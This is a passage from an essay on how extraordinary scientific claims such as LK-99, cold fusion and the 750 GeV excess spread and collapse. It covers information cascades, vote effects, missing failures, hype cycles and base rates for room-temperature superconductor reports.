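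Experiments have given less support to novelty as an explanation. Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024), in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, gave volunteers made-up evidence that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters. The volunteers then played an editorial assistant deciding which new information to pass on to an editor. The odds of passing on information were about 1.5 times as high when it agreed with what they had just learned, even though they found it less surprising. A second experiment, about whether a country should join the European Union, gave a similar result. Whether the information was new to the volunteers made no detectable difference, but they don't seem to have noticed which items were new, so this was a weak test of novelty.

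These results may be compatible. A room-temperature superconductor was surprising as physics and welcome to anyone who already expected technology to transform the world. Its appeal to that group fits bhauth's suggestion about technological optimists. Goebel and colleagues also found that tweets about a political event got fewer retweets the longer after the first report they were posted. If the same holds for science, failed replications start at a disadvantage because they always come after the claim.

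### Copying other people

Sharing is only part of the problem, because people also treat each other's choices as evidence. This is often sensible, but it can go wrong even when everyone reasons perfectly. In 1992, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this happens with a model of information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple version.

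In a simple model, people decide one after another whether to accept or reject a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has one private piece of evidence, or signal, which is correct with probability 2/3. Each can also see what everyone before them decided, but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first person follows their own signal. If the second person's signal agrees with the first decision, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin. Suppose the claim is false. The first person wrongly accepts it with probability 1/3. The second person then also accepts it if their signal is wrong too (1/3), or if it is right but the coin comes up "accept" (2/3 × 1/2, another 1/3). The chance that both accept is therefore 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. The other cases work the same way:

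| First two decisions | If the claim is false | If the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| Both reject | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| One of each | 2/9 | 2/9 |

If the first two people both accept, the odds that the claim is true are 5/9 to 2/9, or 2.5 to 1. The third person's own signal can double or halve those odds, but even an unfavourable signal leaves them at 1.25 to 1, so the third person accepts either way. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from that decision and is in the same position as the third, so they accept too, as does everyone after them. If the first two disagree, their signals cancel and the process starts again with the third person.

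A cascade is therefore almost certain to start eventually. When the claim is false, the chance that a given pair of people both accept it is 2/9, and the chance that they agree either way is 7/9. The chance that everyone ends up accepting it is 2/9 divided by 7/9, which is 2/7, or about 29%. One person deciding alone would be wrong 1/3 of the time, so watching the crowd helps only slightly. If people could see each other's evidence instead of just their decisions, a large group would almost always get the right answer.

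The number of people who accept the claim is a poor guide to how good the evidence is. Once a cascade has started, a thousand acceptances provide only as much evidence as the first two, which justify odds of 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance that the claim is true.

The model also assumes even prior odds, which are too high for an extraordinary claim. Suppose the prior is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. A favourable signal doubles the odds to 2 to 49, about 4%, so the first person rejects the claim. So does everyone else, since nobody's decision reveals any evidence. It would take six independent favourable signals, giving odds of 64 to 49, to pass 50%. The danger here is underreaction, because the crowd would go on rejecting a true claim even if its members had plenty of favourable evidence between them. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a real case of copied rejection, in which patients turned down good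 kidneys for transplant because earlier patients had refused them.

The model therefore produces false enthusiasm only if something reduces the evidence people need before joining in. Some readers may start near even odds because they have never heard of the earlier failures. Or people may only be deciding whether to post about the claim, which requires much less confidence than believing it. Suppose people post if they think a claim has more than a 2% chance of being true, and toss a coin at exactly 2%. The calculation is then the same as before, with 2% in place of 50%. If one of 50 such claims is true, everybody would end up posting about roughly 14 of the false ones. Someone who sees everybody posting about a claim should therefore give it about a 5% chance of being true. A reader who assumes that everyone posting believes the claim will be far too confident in it, even though none of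 the people posting made a mistake.

Early posters with some expertise can make matters worse. If the first person's evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, the second person follows the first instead of tossing a coin when their evidence conflicts. Everyone's decision then depends on a single signal, which is right only a little more than two-thirds of the time, compared with 5/7 in the basic model. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that in the ancient Hebrew high court the most junior judges voted first, which reduced the influence of senior judges on the others. On social media, someone with a physics degree can post a confident opinion before anyone else does.

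People who stick with their own evidence improve the outcome for those who come later. If everyone who was undecided followed their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 2/7 to 1/5. Expressing degrees of belief also helps. A "like" looks the same whether the person thinks the claim has a 3% or a 90% chance of being true, but an exact probability lets later readers see and use what that person's own evidence added. In many versions of the model, this is enough to prevent cascades altogether.

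Cascades are fragile, too. At odds of 2.5 to 1, one unfavourable public signal lowers the odds to 1.25 to 1. The next person with an unfavourable signal of their own will then reject the claim. A crowd in a cascade should therefore change its mind quickly when public evidence arrives. A crowd that still believes a claim after several failed replications must have some reason other than the cascade.

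Real people don't follow the model exactly. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should*, combined 13 laboratory experiments and found that participants copied others too little. On average, they went against their own signal only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, though they should have done so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right.

Long runs of agreement can lead people to ignore better evidence of their own. In an experiment reported in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018), seven people guessed in turn which of two possibilities was the real one, using signals that were right two-thirds of the time. Other participants watched and then guessed privately, some with signals that were right 86% of the time. A run of identical public guesses never contained more information than two of the weaker signals, so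 the well-informed participants should always have trusted their own. But when the public guesses that contradicted their signal outnumbered those that matched it by four or more, the average well-informed participant followed the majority. These participants would have earned more if they had never seen the other guesses.

People seem to learn too little from a few of other people's choices and too much from a long run of them. The second error looks more relevant to a forum post with thousands of likes. Online discussion may also be more persuasive than the choices in laboratory games, because people argue for a claim as well as acting on it. In an experiment by Schotter and colleagues, participants followed advice from the previous person more readily than they copied that person's action, although in theory the two carried the same information. None of these experiments involved scientific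 claims, and people may not guess about physics the way they guess in a laboratory game.

### Visible votes

Websites count other people's choices and often use the counts to decide what to show next. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of seeing such counts in 2006 with an online market of 48 songs by little-known bands. More than 14,000 people took part. Some saw only the songs, while others joined one of eight separate "worlds" where they could see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the popularity of the rest varied a great deal between worlds. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the correlation between the popularity rankings of separate markets as positive but very low.

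This result is a reason to be cautious about attributing LK-99's fame to some special quality. If July 2023 could be repeated eight times, the material might become a sensation in some versions and remain a curiosity in others. It had already appeared in a Korean journal that April with little response. The comparison with music is limited, though, because musical taste has no right answer, whereas replication can test a scientific claim.

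Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran an experiment in conditions closer to those of a forum. In their study, published in 2013, they randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a social news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no similar lasting effect because other users corrected them.

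If votes on scientific claims work the same way, the effect of chance early approval would last while that of chance early disapproval would fade, which would favour enthusiasm. The random assignment makes the effect on votes convincing, but the effect's importance for science is less clear, because its size varied by topic and an upvote can mean "interesting" or "funny" as easily as "true". Doubtful comments can also collect early upvotes, so on a forum where the first readers are sceptics, the same mechanism would raise a debunking's score.

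### Missing failures

So far, everyone has had the same evidence, and the problem has been how people respond to it. But readers often see only filtered evidence, which someone chose to share, so they need to consider what people would have kept to themselves.

Suppose 100 groups try to make a new superconductor. If the claim is true, each has a 50% chance of an apparent success. If it is false, each still has a 3% chance, about the rate at which Yuan and colleagues found false zeros in a different material. If one group, chosen before anyone knows the results, appears to succeed, the likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 3, or about 17, which would raise a prior of 2% to about 25%.

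Suppose the other groups stay silent and a reader hears only that somebody has succeeded. At least one success is almost certain if the claim is true, but there is also a 95% chance of one if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.05, and the probability that the claim is true barely rises from 2%. The successful group did the same experiment and got the same result as in the earlier case, so the two cases differ only in how the news reached the reader.

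Researchers can have honest reasons for staying silent about a failed replication. A group that fails with a vague recipe may reasonably suspect its own work and try again before saying anything, while a group with a levitating fragment can post a video the same afternoon. Explaining a failure also takes longer than showing a success. Hyun-Tak Kim's video appeared three days after the LK-99 preprints, but the Stuttgart group's pure crystals didn't appear until mid-August.

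Some failed attempts to replicate LK-99 did become public. Laboratories in India and China posted failures within nine days, and these were newsworthy because so many people were waiting for results. Failures are also harder to hide when an attempt is announced in advance. When Ross Colman's colleagues in Prague let the public watch a replication live, viewers could be sure of hearing about the result either way. One such attempt can be more informative than several successes that were not announced beforehand. Nobody knows how many LK-99 attempts went unreported, so nobody can say how much the missing results distorted the overall picture.

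### One source counted many times

Even complete evidence can mislead people who count it more than once. Suppose a video doubles the odds of a claim, which should raise its probability from 2% to about 4%. A reader who sees the video in five different posts and treats each as separate support doubles the odds five times and ends up at about 40%.

This mistake is easy to make because the posts may look independent. They may come from a newspaper, an investor and a physicist, but if all three rely on the same misleading video, they will all be wrong. Experiments on copying suggest that people have trouble accounting for this. March and Ziegelmeyer describe a study by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which participants saw the choices of a group that had learned from an earlier group. The participants tended to ignore the overlap and so imitated too much.

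Separate experiments can also share a source of error. Every laboratory that followed the original LK-99 recipe used ingredients containing sulfur and copper, so any of them could have made copper sulfide and seen the same sudden drop in resistance. Ten such reports would have shown that the drop was real, but they would have been weak evidence that superconductivity caused it. As with OPERA's faulty cable, repeating the measurement could not rule out the shared flaw. The sulfur-free crystals were more informative because they could not contain copper sulfide.

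Double counting can also inflate doubt. Ten articles quoting the same sceptical physicist contain one opinion, and ten attempts that failed because people misread the same vague instruction are closer to one failure than to ten. Double counting probably inflates enthusiasm more at first, because for a few days people have only the original claim to repeat.

### Exaggeration at the source

People sometimes blame online communities for exaggeration that was already in the original claim. The title of the six-author LK-99 preprint referred to levitation at room temperature, while the caveat that the levitation was not perfect appeared in the text. Most people who shared the claim would have seen the title first.

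In the best-known study of the problem, published in 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 medical press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. About a third of the press releases made a stronger claim about cause and effect than the paper did. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The pattern was similar for health advice and for applying animal research to people.

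This direct evidence about scientific claims suggests that much of the exaggeration in the news begins at universities. It doesn't prove that press releases caused the news exaggeration, because press officers and journalists may each be inclined to exaggerate the same papers. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage, so the universities may have gained nothing by exaggerating.

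Journals might contribute by accepting weaker evidence for more interesting results. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy suggested this in 2021, after finding that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated. They used results from large replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Publishing a failed replication had little effect on how often the original paper was cited, and only 12% of later citations acknowledged the failure.

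This comparison calls for caution because the projects covered fairly few papers, and citation counts are so uneven that a few famous papers can shift an average. In 2023, by contrast, Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely more than 14,000 psychology papers were to replicate, and found no relationship between those estimates and how often other researchers cited the papers. They also found that papers with more media attention were less likely to replicate. Their replication scores were predictions rather than experimental results, but it is plausible that a bias towards exciting results is weak among specialists and stronger in the news.

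### What happens after a retraction

A retraction is about the clearest form doubt can take, since a journal formally withdraws the paper. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* compares the online attention received by 3,097 retracted papers with that received by their retraction notices. Overall there was no meaningful difference, with the original drawing more attention in 1,056 cases and the notice in 1,016. But among the 168 papers that had been popular to begin with, the original drew more attention in 156 cases, and ten of the notices got none.

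The second result needs some discounting, because if papers are chosen for drawing unusual attention, almost anything connected with them will have drawn less than the papers themselves. Still, those are the papers that matter here, since extraordinary claims that few people noticed can't mislead many. People who saw a popular claim could easily have missed its withdrawal.

Retractions also often come too late to slow the spread of a claim. In 2022 Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát compared several thousand retracted papers with similar papers that were not retracted. The retracted papers had drawn more attention after publication, both in the news and on social media. By the time they were retracted, people had largely stopped discussing the findings, and most of the new discussion was about the retraction. But Twitter posts about these papers had also been more critical than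 posts about the others, so some readers had seen doubts early.

Scientists respond to retractions, but incompletely. *Continued use of retracted papers* reviews earlier counts, including one in which citations fell after retraction for 240 of 250 papers. In an older count, 235 retracted papers received 2,034 citations after their withdrawal. Some of those citations may have been warnings, because researchers also cite papers to criticise them.

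## Does the same cycle of hype and disappointment repeat, and what does it cost?

The best-known account of how excitement about a technology rises and falls is the hype cycle, which the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. In this cycle, public expectations climb steeply, collapse and then recover to a settled level. Expectations for LK-99 climbed and collapsed in less than a month. If most claims followed the same curve, readers could discount the early excitement and would have some reason to expect a recovery after a collapse.

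### The Gartner hype cycle

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divide the hype curve into five phases. First, a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually when only laboratory prototypes exist. Coverage then builds to a "peak of inflated expectations". When early products disappoint, the press turns negative and the technology falls into a "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", companies that persist learn what the technology is good for. The "plateau of productivity" begins when about 30% of the intended customers have adopted the technology or are adopting it. Linden and Fenn attribute the curve's first rise to media speculation and its second to better products and wider use. They say most technologies follow this curve because the people reacting to them stay the same.

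The hype cycle model also allows many exceptions. A normal technology takes five to eight years to go through the cycle, but a slow one can take two decades, and some fast ones skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, such as biometrics and artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghosts" stay in the trough for a long time, and others become extinct before they reach the plateau. It is therefore hard to think of a history that would count against the model. A technology's place on the curve is also a poor guide to its future. Video on demand, for example, was classed as a ghost in 2003 but later became widespread.

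Researchers who compared Gartner's curve with data were critical. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar cells and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it, they also checked Gartner's results against counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the approach, in which Gartner's analysts placed technologies on the curve by consensus, and suggested that Gartner base its analyses on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's databases and found mismatches with its reports. They thought the idea of hype was worth keeping, but not necessarily Gartner's curve.

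In 2024, The Economist's *Free exchange* column used Gartner's past hype cycle charts to trace what became of individual technologies. Perhaps a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Many others became widely used without those swings, and six in ten of those that fell into the "trough of disillusionment" never recovered. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites contrary evidence from a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 technologies, most of which went through all five stages of the cycle.

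These results are so far apart that the two analyses probably use different standards for what counts as following the curve. Attention to almost anything new rises and then falls, so under a loose standard nearly everything will show a peak and a decline. Gartner's distinctive prediction is the recovery, and by The Economist's count the recovery usually doesn't happen.

The timing also varies a great deal. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, describe a study by Van Lente and colleagues that counted *New York Times* articles about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. The three curves differed dramatically. Gene therapy took twenty years to peak, and its second peak was more than 20% higher than the first. Shi and Herniman also note that users of the model treat its vertical axis sometimes as visibility and sometimes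 as expectation. A count of articles measures only visibility, so even a perfect match with the model would not show what people believed.

Interest in a field can also recover simply because of a new discovery, rather than a change of mood. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) tracked research topics by their share of all physics papers and found that work on superconductivity picked up again after the discovery of high-temperature superconductors.

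The main problem with applying Gartner's hype cycle to extraordinary claims is that it describes technologies that companies can improve, and no amount of work can make a false claim true. Even among the technologies Gartner chose to chart, most that fell never recovered, and the odds were surely much worse for LK-99 after it had failed its replications. Yet someone who still believed in LK-99 in September 2023 could have used the curve to say that it was merely in the trough.

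### How physicists chase a surprising result

Particle physicists call the rush to write papers about a surprising, unconfirmed result "ambulance chasing". Because the papers are dated, this rush is easier to measure than public excitement. *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* (Backović, 2016) models how these papers accumulate.

On 15 December 2015, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, announced that the ATLAS experiment had recorded more pairs of photons than expected with a combined energy of about 750 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The rival CMS experiment had recorded a smaller excess at about the same energy. A new particle that decayed into two photons would produce such an excess. It would have been the first particle found outside the Standard Model, the theory that covers all the known ones.

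Backović assumes that the number of papers on any day is random, with an average that depends only on the time since the announcement. That average never rises, and it eventually falls to zero as physicists lose interest and run out of ideas. In one version of the model it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of days since the announcement. The expected total after T days is then

N(T) = a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

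where a sets the scale. A second parameter, b, stretches or compresses time, partly to allow for weekends and holidays. The total never quite stops growing, but it slows down so much that each doubling of the time since the announcement adds about the same number of papers. In the other version, the daily average falls exponentially and the total levels off:

N(T) = A × (1 − e^(−BT))

Backović fitted both versions to nine episodes, including the OPERA neutrinos and the 750 GeV excess, and the data rarely strayed outside the expected range of random variation. The exponential version usually matched the whole history better, because papers nearly stop once somebody refutes the result. The 1/t version gave better forecasts from early data. These fits support the model less than they may seem to, because a cumulative count can never go down. Any burst of papers that tails off will therefore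 produce a similar curve, and two adjustable numbers are enough to fit most such curves.

Forecasting is a harder test. From the first 50 days of data, Backović predicted 271 papers on the excess by 1 June 2016, give or take 33, and 304 by 1 September, give or take 34. But the total had already reached 263 by 1 March, according to a talk the theorist Alessandro Strumia gave that spring (Strumia 2016). Estimates of the final number vary. Sanz put it at about 300 in *X(750)*, a talk on the lessons of the affair, which would make the forecast excellent. Vice's *the dark cloud of high energy physics* counted 547, and other physicists spoke of about 500. If the higher figures are right, the model missed nearly half of the papers.

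The model's error most likely comes from its assumption that interest can only fall. Backović considered that papers might inspire further papers, but expected this effect to be brief. The experiments also presented updated results at a conference in March, which could have revived interest. Either effect would have produced more papers than the model allows.

In August 2016 the experiments presented much more data, and the bump was gone. *Bump-hunting in LHC ttbar events* (2016), which was already under review, added a note calling the original excess a statistical fluctuation. Unlike the OPERA result, the excess did not come from a mistake with the equipment.

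### Were the theorists fooled?

*After the hangover* (2016), a particle physicist's post on the blog Resonaances, defends the theorists' reaction. Chance alone would produce a bump as large as the one ATLAS saw, at that particular energy, about once in 10,000 tries. Combining the available data from both experiments lowered the probability to about 1 in 100,000. The measurement was also simple, and a theory with a suitable particle was easy to write down.

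But ATLAS had looked for bumps at many energies, and the chance of luck alone producing one this large somewhere in the plot was about 1 in 40. The collaboration stressed this weaker figure. One commenter on the post added that the experiments had published more than a thousand other plots. If each had a 1 in 40 chance of containing such a bump, about 25 would have one by luck. The best counterargument was that two experiments had seen an excess at the same energy, while the 1 in 40 figure covered only a single plot.

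Some people were doubtful from the start. The day after the announcement, Telescoper's *A Bump at the Large Hadron Collider* (2015) noted that a naive reading of the statistics seemed to put the odds in favour of a real detection at more than 6,000 to 1. The blogger offered to stake £1 against £6,000 that future measurements would not confirm it, a bet that anyone who took those odds literally should have accepted. The post also noted that ten theory papers had already appeared, none of which explained the bump as noise.

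The theorists may not have believed in the particle either. Strumia wrote on one of his slides that the bump was maybe the main discovery in 30 years, or maybe the main statistical fluctuation. K.C. Kong, a co-author of one of the few papers on the excess that *Physical Review Letters*, the leading journal, accepted, said of theorists' ideas in general that "probably most of ideas are wrong — but we learn from them" (University of Kansas' *Physicist offers leading theory about mysterious Large Hadron Collider excess* (2016)). Such a paper takes a few weeks to write, collects citations even if the bump is a fluctuation, and can make a career if the particle is real. So a theorist who gave the particle a 5% chance could sensibly write about it. Theorists put a lot of effort into these papers, but that is poor evidence that they were overconfident.

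### Cold fusion, faster-than-light neutrinos and arsenic life

Three older episodes show how quickly scientists found objections to a claim when news travelled by different means.

Fleischmann and Pons announced cold fusion at a press conference at the University of Utah on 23 March 1989, before their paper appeared. Other scientists worked from news reports and faxed copies of the manuscript. Within days, physicists objected that enough fusion to explain the reported heat should have released a deadly number of neutrons. On 10 April a group at Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, but it withdrew the claim a few days later because its detector was sensitive to heat. At a meeting of the American Physical Society on 1 May, researchers from Caltech reported finding no fusion and explained how the Utah team could have mismeasured the heat. That November, a panel advising the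 US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for cold fusion.

Bruce Lewenstein, who studies science communication at Cornell University, helped build an archive of the affair and wrote two papers about it in 1995. Scientists learned about each other's experiments from television, faxes, email and phone calls, and information did not pass in an orderly way from laboratories to journals to newspapers. In the early weeks, so much communication made it harder to tell what anyone had found. Lewenstein also studied the discussions on Usenet, a network of public online forums, and concluded that they did little to create scientific knowledge.

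Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reported in *Science* on 2 December 2010 that a bacterium from Mono Lake in California could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, even in its DNA. NASA had said beforehand that its press conference would discuss a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life. Two days later Rosie Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, argued on her blog that the bacteria could have been living on traces of phosphorus in their food, and that the team had not purified the DNA properly. In July 2012 two groups, one including Redfield, reported that the bacterium needed phosphorus, and Redfield's group found no detectable arsenic in its DNA. *Science* retracted the original paper in July 2025. The journal did not allege misconduct, and the authors objected to the retraction.

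In the OPERA case, the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow raised a strong objection within a week. They calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos would lose energy on the way by creating electron-positron pairs, so they could not have arrived with the energies OPERA measured. News of the loose cable came out in February 2012, and the rival ICARUS experiment published its own timing in March.

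| Claim | How the news spread | First serious objection | Settled for most scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion, March 1989 | Press conference, fax, email, Usenet | Within days | About 8 months |
| Arsenic life, December 2010 | Press conference, journal, blogs, Twitter | 2 days | About 19 months; retraction after more than 14 years |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos, September 2011 | Preprint, seminar, blogs | 7 days | About 6 months |

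The last column involves some judgement. Many physicists had given up on cold fusion by May 1989, and Backović puts the end of the OPERA episode slightly later, at about 190 days.

Critics raised serious objections within about a week in all three cases, including cold fusion in 1989. The internet could have sped this up only slightly, but it made the objections easier for outsiders to find. Physicists could hear about a problem with cold fusion by fax, whereas anyone could read Redfield's blog in 2010.

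How long a claim took to settle seems to have depended more on the experiment. Checking OPERA required another detector in the same neutrino beam. Testing the arsenic claim took months of work and promised little recognition, because most specialists already doubted the result. Cold fusion needed only simple equipment, but small amounts of heat are easy to mismeasure, and laboratories reported contradictory results for weeks. LK-99 was cheap to make, its supposed properties were easy to check, and the question was more or less settled in 24 days. With so few cases, this explanation is only plausible.

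### Do communities learn?

One conjecture about LK-99's popularity is that people become more sceptical after a big science story collapses, but that this scepticism later fades. If so, a claim made soon after a well-known failure should get a cool reception.

OPERA's neutrino announcement made headlines even though it came less than ten months after the arsenic paper, on which *Science* had already published eight critical comments. Particle physicists had an even more relevant warning before the 750 GeV excess. In 2014 the BICEP2 telescope team had reported traces of gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe, and theorists had rushed to explain them. Early in 2015 a joint analysis attributed much of the signal to dust in our galaxy. Less than eleven months later, theorists wrote 101 papers about the 750 GeV excess in ten days.

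These examples are evidence against the conjecture as a claim about attention, but weaker evidence against it as a claim about belief. Most physicists assumed that OPERA had made a mistake, perhaps partly because of earlier failures.

In March 2024, Hyun-Tak Kim of the LK-99 team presented a related material called PCPOSOS, which also contained sulfur, at a meeting of the American Physical Society and again claimed room-temperature superconductivity. The talk attracted some coverage but far less excitement than LK-99 had the previous summer. The conjecture predicts this weaker response, but readers may also have reasonably trusted the team less after its last claim failed, without changing their general attitude to science news.

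A claim from unrelated scientists is a better test. Late in 2023, a journal published a report of room-temperature superconductivity in graphite, and it got little public attention. This fits the idea that scepticism had risen, but the graphite paper also had no viral video, and plenty of claims had gone unnoticed before LK-99. Testing the second half of the conjecture, that scepticism fades again, would require repeated surveys of how much people trust new claims, rather than a few famous examples.

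Investors may have learned less than everyone else. Shares in Shinsung Delta Tech, a Korean manufacturer with an indirect stake in the company behind LK-99, rose steeply before Kim's talk and fell afterwards. Some buyers may have believed in the material, but others may have hoped to sell their shares to someone more excited.

Experimenters show better signs of learning. Fleischmann and Pons announced a discovery at a press conference, whereas the OPERA team described its result as an anomaly and asked other physicists to look for the error, and ATLAS emphasised the less impressive of its two statistics. According to Resonaances, the 750 GeV mess "cannot be blamed on experimentalists". Large collaborations have internal reviews and reputations to protect, so they might have been careful even without the example of cold fusion. But a community can at least write this kind of caution into its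 procedures, whereas many readers of each new sensational claim don't remember the last one.

### Harm to research

Andrei Bernevig, the Princeton theorist whose group studied LK-99, told Harris that social media and memes had been "completely detrimental to progress in this field", and that much of the early work had been rushed and unchecked. His group worked more slowly and began by asking what LK-99 was. The best crystal in its batch contained at least three components. His colleague Leslie Schoop pointed out that laboratories have trouble getting matching results from such a mixture, which helps explain why the early reports were so confusing.

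Bernevig is well placed to judge the quality of the work, and the complaint resembles what Lewenstein found about 1989. It is harder to say whether the excitement slowed progress. Without it, fewer groups would have tried the recipe, and the copper sulfide explanation might have taken months to appear. The rush produced a fast answer along with some bad papers, which researchers can usually discard once they have the answer.

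The work also took time from other projects. If 50 groups of three people each spent two weeks on LK-99, that would be 300 person-weeks, or about six years of one person's work. This seems worthwhile even if the claim had only a 1% chance of being true, because it would have transformed electrical engineering.

The 750 GeV papers are harder to defend on these grounds because the collider was going to collect the decisive data in 2016 whatever the theorists did. A commenter on the Resonaances post argued that if the theorists had waited half a year, science would have lost nothing and only individual physicists would have lost citations. Sanz asked in a talk whether ambulance chasing is an exercise in collecting citations, and whether it puts other areas at a disadvantage. According to Resonaances, the papers did make citation counts a worse measure of merit, but fewer of them were probably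 useless than in the field's everyday output.

*Physical Review Letters* limited the damage by being selective. According to Physics World, its editors took informal advice and published four papers that gave readers a sense of the new physics the data would require.

The benefit of a rush depends largely on what people do during it. After the LK-99 claim, people ran laboratory experiments that produced the evidence that ended the excitement, while the photon bump led mostly to theoretical work.

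### Harm to everyone else

Scientific American's *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That's Fine* describes the boom and bust over LK-99 as the scientific method working as it should. Its main concern is that people exaggerated how much a true result would have achieved. Many posts presented the material as an answer to climate change. But most modern power grids lose only about 5% of their energy as heat, and a useful superconductor must also carry large currents, form wires and be cheap to make. An engineer at MIT told the magazine that people working on energy decarbonisation were more worried about materials for batteries. A reader could therefore have judged correctly how likely the claim was to be true and still overreacted by expecting quick benefits if it was.

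This mistake matters most when money is involved. Shares in American Superconductor, a US company with no stake in LK-99, rose by more than half on 1 August 2023 and soon fell back. Shares in several Korean companies jumped in the same way, and some of those companies had to explain that they had nothing to do with the material. Earlier sellers gained most of what late buyers lost, so the total damage was smaller than the price swings suggest. But the people who lost money were probably those who had trusted the excitement most.

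Governments can lose public money in the same way. In April 1989, two weeks after the press conference, Utah's legislature set aside $5 million for cold fusion research. The institute this money funded closed in 1991. The legislature's main mistake was not waiting a few more weeks for the Caltech results.

The embarrassment that follows hype can also do harm. Huw Price argues that cold fusion became a "reputation trap", a subject that scientists avoid because even investigating it would damage their standing. If Price is right, the hype of 1989 led to decades of underreaction, which could have been its most harmful effect if there had been something to find. In 2019 a team of about 30 researchers funded by Google reported on several years of new experiments. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but they developed better instruments for measuring heat and for studying how metals absorb hydrogen.

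## How often do dramatic claims turn out to be true?

The excitement over LK-99 would have been easier to discount if more people had known how similar claims had fared. In August 2023 N. Peter Armitage, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told New York magazine that there had been "many, many reports of room-temperature superconductivity, but none have ever panned out". That was true, but calculating a base rate requires counting both claims and successes, and nobody keeps a full record of either. Several fields have partial counts, but these define claims and successes differently.

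### Room-temperature superconductors

By the mid-2000s, more than 20 papers had reported evidence of superconductivity near or above room temperature, according to the book *Room-Temperature Superconductivity*. Paul Chu, whose group helped discover the first superconductor that works in liquid nitrogen, called such unconfirmed reports "unidentified superconducting objects", or USOs. Luo (2025), in *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, put the total number of reports at "dozens" over 50 years and wrote that no other group had been able to reproduce any of them.

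The count of zero successes is reliable, because physicists could hardly have overlooked a confirmed room-temperature superconductor. The number of attempts is much less certain. Neither author gives a full list, so it's unclear whether two papers about one material count once or twice. The number also depends on how room temperature is defined. Luo sets it at 300 kelvin (27 °C), which excludes both of Ranga Dias's best-known claims, at 15 °C and 21 °C. Other writers include anything above the freezing point of water.

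A claim that nobody has reproduced has not necessarily been refuted. LK-99 was unusual because many laboratories tested it within weeks. The review *High-temperature superconductors* (2019) mentions a report that graphite soaked in alkanes, the hydrocarbons found in petrol and wax, behaves like a superconductor above room temperature. It lists this among claims that either lack magnetic measurements or have not been reproduced. *What Tc Tells* (2014) blames faulty or misinterpreted experiments for a number of USOs (unidentified superconducting objects), but argues that others deserve another look. A few might conceivably be real, though this becomes less likely the longer a report goes without confirmation.

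The 2019 review also notes that these reports became more frequent after the discovery of the copper-oxide superconductors in 1986. This real breakthrough seems to have led to more false claims, presumably because more people were looking and superconductivity at high temperatures no longer seemed absurd.

Dias's two claims had better credentials than most because *Nature* published them. In October 2020 Dias's group at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity at 15 °C and about 2.6 million atmospheres in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen. Hirsch (2021) argued in *On the ac magnetic susceptibility of a room temperature superconductor* that the magnetic data were probably fraudulent. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022. The second paper, about the lutetium compound, appeared in March 2023, and the journal retracted it that November after most of Dias's co-authors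 asked it to. By mid-2024 journals had retracted five of Dias's papers. An investigation for the university concluded that Dias had committed research misconduct, which Dias denied. By November 2024 Dias no longer worked at the university.

Publication in a leading journal was therefore not enough to make such a claim reliable. But the two papers came from one laboratory and probably failed for related reasons, so they shouldn't count as two separate failures in an estimate of how likely another group's claim is to be true.

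### Surprises that held up

Superconductivity research has also produced surprising claims that turned out to be true. In April 1986 Georg Bednorz and K. Alex Müller, of IBM's laboratory near Zurich, submitted a paper on a copper oxide that seemed to superconduct at up to about 35 kelvin. The record had stood at 23 kelvin since 1973, and most physicists did not expect an oxide to break it. The paper's title included the cautious word "possible." By the end of the year groups in Tokyo and Houston had reproduced the result. Early in 1987 Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu and their colleagues reached 93 kelvin with a related compound, which other laboratories made within weeks. Bednorz and Müller won the Nobel Prize that October.

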